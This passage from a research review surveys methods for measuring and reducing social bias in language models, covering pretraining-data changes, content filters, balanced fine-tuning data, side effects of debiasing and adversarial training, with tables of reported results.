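In an earlier experiment, Biderman and colleagues (2023) resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, a family of open language models they released. They swapped gendered pronouns in the text used late in pretraining, which reduced the models' measured gender bias. This takes much less computation than retraining a whole model, but it can't undo all the effects of the text used earlier.

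Later work on the same models suggests that the timing matters. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave the saved copies sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked for the gender of one of the people. The model with 6.9 billion parameters did about equally well on "male" and "female" answers until roughly step 80,000. After that, it became better and more confident when the right answer was "male". Stopping at that point would have reduced the difference between genders on their fairness measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%.

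This result differs from that for the small BERT-like model, which picked up most of its bias early. The tests differ too, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A late change to the text may work better against a bias that appears late. Patel and colleagues tested only one kind of bias, and caution that stopping training early works around the bias without really removing it.

### Web pages, Wikipedia and news in Indonesian

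Choosing a different source of text is simpler than editing the text. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained three BERT-like models from random weights, each on a different Indonesian corpus for 500,000 steps. They tested the models on 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a local stereotype. In one pair, for example, Sundanese people are friendly in one sentence and stiff in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version.

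| Training text | Final score | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 0.585 | 318 |
| Wikipedia | 0.555 | 302 |
| News articles | 0.546 | 297 |

Hanif and colleagues attribute the higher score to the unfiltered web text. This is plausible, but the gap between web pages and news is only 21 pairs out of 544, which could be partly chance. The corpora also differ in subject and style. A more direct test would compare the web crawl with a filtered version of the same crawl, but their six training mixes did not include one.

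The other three mixes added text in Javanese and Sundanese, two local languages. Replacing a fifth of the Indonesian text with text in these languages raised bias in almost every language tested. One exception was the mix with the most local-language text, which had a lower bias score in Indonesian than the web crawl alone. Existing models adapted to languages in the region also became more biased. One of them, Sailor2-8B, scored 6.1 points higher on average than the model it was built from.

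Hanif and colleagues suggest that greater fluency in a language strengthens stereotypes along with other associations. This fits the link between performance and bias in the BabyLM models. A model that barely understands Javanese has to guess, so it will score near 50% and appear fair. That apparent fairness may disappear as the model's Javanese improves.

### What pretraining filters remove

Developers already edit pretraining text on a large scale by filtering out pages or sentences they consider harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters on sentences from 102,727 English web documents. Two were lists of banned words, one for slurs and one for sexual terms, and two were classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive language.

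At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. The table shows what percentage of these each word list had flagged, by the identity mentioned.

| Identity mentioned | Sexual-word list | Slur list |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender | 48.5 | 5.7 |
| Transgender | 76.8 | 3.5 |

The sexual-word list, which flags any text containing a listed word regardless of context, also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women, 47.3% of those that mentioned men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The two classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences, so the problem is mainly with the list. That list helped filter C4, the corpus used to train Google's T5 models.

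These percentages don't show how much text about each group the filters remove from the web as a whole, because the comparison includes only sentences that had already been flagged. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about men and 10 of 1,000 about women. If the word list accounts for five of the flagged sentences about men and six of those about women, its rates are 50% and 60%, even though the filters remove the same number of sentences about each group.

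Two other results suggest that the filters remove too much. Three guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Stranisci and colleagues also had two students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One described a film with a Black drag queen among its characters. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentage for ordinary flagged text could be lower.

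All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences in which one guardrail detected toxic or demeaning content. Some were advertisements for sexual services, which the students often wanted to remove because the advertisements treated women as commodities. A list of words can't distinguish an advertisement from a film review, so a better filter would have to assess how a sentence portrays a group.

In the toxicity experiment, deleting toxic text lowered the small model's stereotype scores. But a filter that also deletes harmless mentions of the people it is meant to protect could leave a model with less information about them, and the two stereotype tests would not measure this harm.

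### Balanced fine-tuning data

Many organisations that cannot pretrain a large model can still fine-tune one. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four training methods and four prompting methods for making chat models' answers less biased.

Most of the training methods used 8,497 examples from StereoSet. Each example has an opening, such as a physicist getting ready for work, and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the continuation that contradicts the stereotype. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer that continuation over the stereotypical one.

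Of the examples, 3,923 were on race, 3,262 on professions, 993 on gender and only 319 on religion. The researchers resampled them to get about 2,100 of each, so each example on religion appeared almost seven times on average. The resulting data is balanced in the sense that each type of bias has about the same number of examples, not that men and women appear equally often.

Balanced data gave less biased answers in 10 of 16 comparisons (62.5%). This is weak evidence, because 16 coin flips produce at least 10 heads about 23% of the time. The average gain was only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the six worse results may be a misprint, since the paper gives the same model a score of 41.17 in this comparison and 81.17 in its main results. If the higher figure is right, balanced data gave less biased answers in 11 comparisons. The most consistent result was for DPO on one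 of the two tests, where balanced data improved all four models' scores by 0.05 to 2.85 points.

That test, BBQ, uses questions that can't be answered from the text. For example, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the question is which one is productive. The other test, FairMT-Bench, evaluates the last answer in a five-turn conversation. The next table shows the average of the published scores for the four ordinary chat models, where a score is the percentage of answers judged free of bias.

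| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Training on separate rewards for helpful and harmless answers | 44.2 | 59.5 |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Prompt: review the first answer | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 88.4 | 76.3 |
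| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 81.2 | 95.1 |

Prompts generally worked better than training. Of the training methods, only subtracting a bias vector came close to prompting on BBQ. This method involves training a biased copy of the model, calculating how its weights differ from the original's, and moving the original's weights in the opposite direction. It also damaged the models' other abilities, lowering accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect by 13 to 34 percentage points.

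The BBQ score is a flawed measure of fairness because it counts an answer as unbiased if the model declines to choose or picks the person the stereotype disfavours. A model that always named the wheelchair user would score 100, even though it had only reversed the stereotype.

Other work limits both findings. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several debiasing prompts on different models and found none that consistently stopped existing biases from carrying over into the answers. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on writing descriptions that contained both assertive and caring traits. After DPO on 750 examples, only 4.5% of the descriptions had both, about 95 points below supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, a preference for one text over another doesn't teach the model that both traits are required. DPO may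 therefore suit a choice between two answers better than a fixed rule about content.

### When reducing one bias makes another worse

Xu and colleagues found that DPO on gender examples alone worked about as well as DPO on all four types of bias, which suggests that reducing one bias can reduce others. Supervised fine-tuning, however, worked best with examples of all four.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for side effects more systematically. They tested four methods on ten models, each time targeting bias about only one of gender, race, religion or profession. None of the methods changes the training text. One adds instructions to the prompt, one edits a small part of the weights, and two remove a bias direction from the activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring.

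This gave 160 experiments, each evaluated on all four types of bias. Of the 640 evaluations, 160 measured the bias the experiment targeted and 480 measured one of the other three.

| Evaluation | Number | Statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted bias | 160 | 20.6% improved (about 33) |
| Other biases | 480 | 31.5% worsened (about 151) |

"Worsened" here doesn't always mean more biased. The score combines a model's preference for stereotypes, S, with its coherence, C, which is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one:

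score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 but also lowers C to 78, the score falls to 70.2, even though the model prefers stereotypes less often. Some of the 151 cases may therefore be losses of coherence, which are still a problem, but a different one from replacing one prejudice with another.

When bias is measured only by the preference for stereotypes, the weight-editing method reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of experiments, the prompt in 45%, and the two activation methods in 42.5% and 35%. The weight-editing method seems to have been trained on the same StereoSet examples that the researchers used for testing, which may have improved its results.

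Side effects were largest for religion, which Chand and colleagues think is hard for models to separate from race and gender. They also note that the test has few examples on religion. It has only 78, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. The averages for professions are more reliable because they are based on 827 examples. Targeting race lowered the combined score for professions by 3.2 points on average, about as much as targeting professions did.

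The corpus experiments could have similar side effects that the results don't show, because Trhlik and colleagues average over all types of bias. A gender-swapped corpus could reduce gender stereotypes a lot and increase religious ones a little, and the average would still fall.

### Adversarial training and generative models

An adversary can also be used during pretraining. In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning* (2023), Ernst, Marton and colleagues continued pretraining BERT on first sentences from online biographies. BERT predicted hidden words while an adversary predicted the person's gender from the same representation, with gradient reversal between the adversary and BERT. They froze ten of the 13 layers and discarded the adversary after training, which took only about 18 hours on one graphics processor.

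They also trained a control model on biographies but without an adversary, to separate the adversary's effect from that of the extra text. They then had each model complete sentences from Wikipedia about men and women. Software rated the sentiment of each result and its regard, meaning how favourably it describes the person. The table gives z-scores for the difference between men and women. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

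| Model | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.07 | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Control | 9.72 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 9.78 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 9.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Real Wikipedia endings | – | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 |

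The stronger adversary reduced all four differences compared with the control, with almost no increase in perplexity. The weaker one reduced only two. The control was essential because the extra biographies alone more than halved the original model's difference in positive sentiment.

The benefit partly carried over to predicting occupations, where the true positive rate gap was smaller than for the original and control models. But Ernst and colleagues had to freeze more layers than usual during fine-tuning to preserve this benefit, which lowered accuracy. Down-sampling the labelled biographies gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

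BERT is small by current standards, and its main task is filling in missing words. Ernst and colleagues also describe a dialogue system from 2020 that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch with an adversary, again far smaller than a modern chat model. Work on larger models uses the word "adversarial" for other things:

- *Fairness Mediator* (2025) tested an "adversarial debiasing neutralizer" on Llama chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It changes the activations while the model answers, to even out stereotyped associations. On one model, it brought the religious bias score on BBQ from about 10% to about −1%, where zero means no bias.
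- *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) changes attributes such as race in the input, compares Llama 3's answers and corrects those that look unfair. It improved fairness by up to 27 percentage points when predicting whether people would reoffend, without any training.

Neither trains a large model against a second network that predicts gender or race. None of the eight methods in BiasFreeBench, which Xu and colleagues chose as mainstream, does this either. Researchers instead use fine-tuning on selected answers, training on preferences, edits to weights or activations, and prompts. That list reflects published research, so it may not match what companies do with their own models.

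The need for labels is likely an obstacle to using adversarial debiasing on general training text. Each biography describes one person of known gender, so the adversary has a clear label to predict. An ordinary web page may mention several people or none, and rarely records who wrote it. A chat model also has much more reason to encode gender than a CV scorer does, because it has to translate pronouns and discuss medical conditions. Hiding gender throughout its representations would damage abilities its users need.
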